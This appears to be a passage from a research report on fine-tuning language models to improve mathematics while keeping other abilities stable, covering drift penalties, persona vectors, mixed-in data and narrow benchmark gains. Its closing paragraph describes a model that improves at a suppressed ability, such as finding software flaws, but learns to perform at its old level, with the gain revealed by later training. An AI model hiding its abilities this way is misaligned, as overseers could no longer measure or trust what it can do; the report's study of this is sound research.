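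The other remedies had greater drawbacks. The drift penalty roughly halved the behaviour that training was meant to teach. It also stopped the model from learning algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped: accuracy stayed at 0 to 1% instead of reaching 30 to 38%. But it didn't cause this problem with questions in Faroese, a language that post-training data rarely includes. The penalty seems to hurt most when the new task contradicts what the model already does.

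The persona vector failed with reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training, but fell to 38% with a strong persona vector. Mixing ordinary examples into the reinforcement learning did no harm.

### How far one ability can move alone

Specialised models can be much better at one ability than is usual for their size. The mathematics model Llemma 7B averages 34.7 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.3 for the general-purpose Llama 2 of the same size. But Huang and colleagues, who reported these scores, did not test Llemma in other subjects, so the comparison doesn't show whether its other abilities changed.

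Training for a particular test has even narrower effects. In one case, practice on multiple-choice questions raised scores only in that format. The Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder models that scored far higher than their compression would predict may be further examples. A developer can raise one benchmark score alone, but if scores on related benchmarks don't rise too, the gain is weak evidence that the ability has improved.

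The evidence suggests that developers can greatly improve a model's mathematical ability while most of its other abilities change much less. To keep the other abilities from declining, they can train on the model's own answers, limit how far the model drifts from its original state, or mix in other tasks. These measures take extra data or computing, and a strict limit on drift can also prevent the model from learning the new skill.

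These studies barely address the separate problem of stopping other abilities from rising. A developer might want a model that is excellent at mathematics but no better at finding security flaws in software. Mixed-in examples worked against misalignment because the researchers could show the model good answers to ordinary questions. To hold back an ability in the same way, a developer would have to train the model to keep performing at its old level. The model might then improve but learn to perform as before, and a small amount of further training could reveal the improvement.
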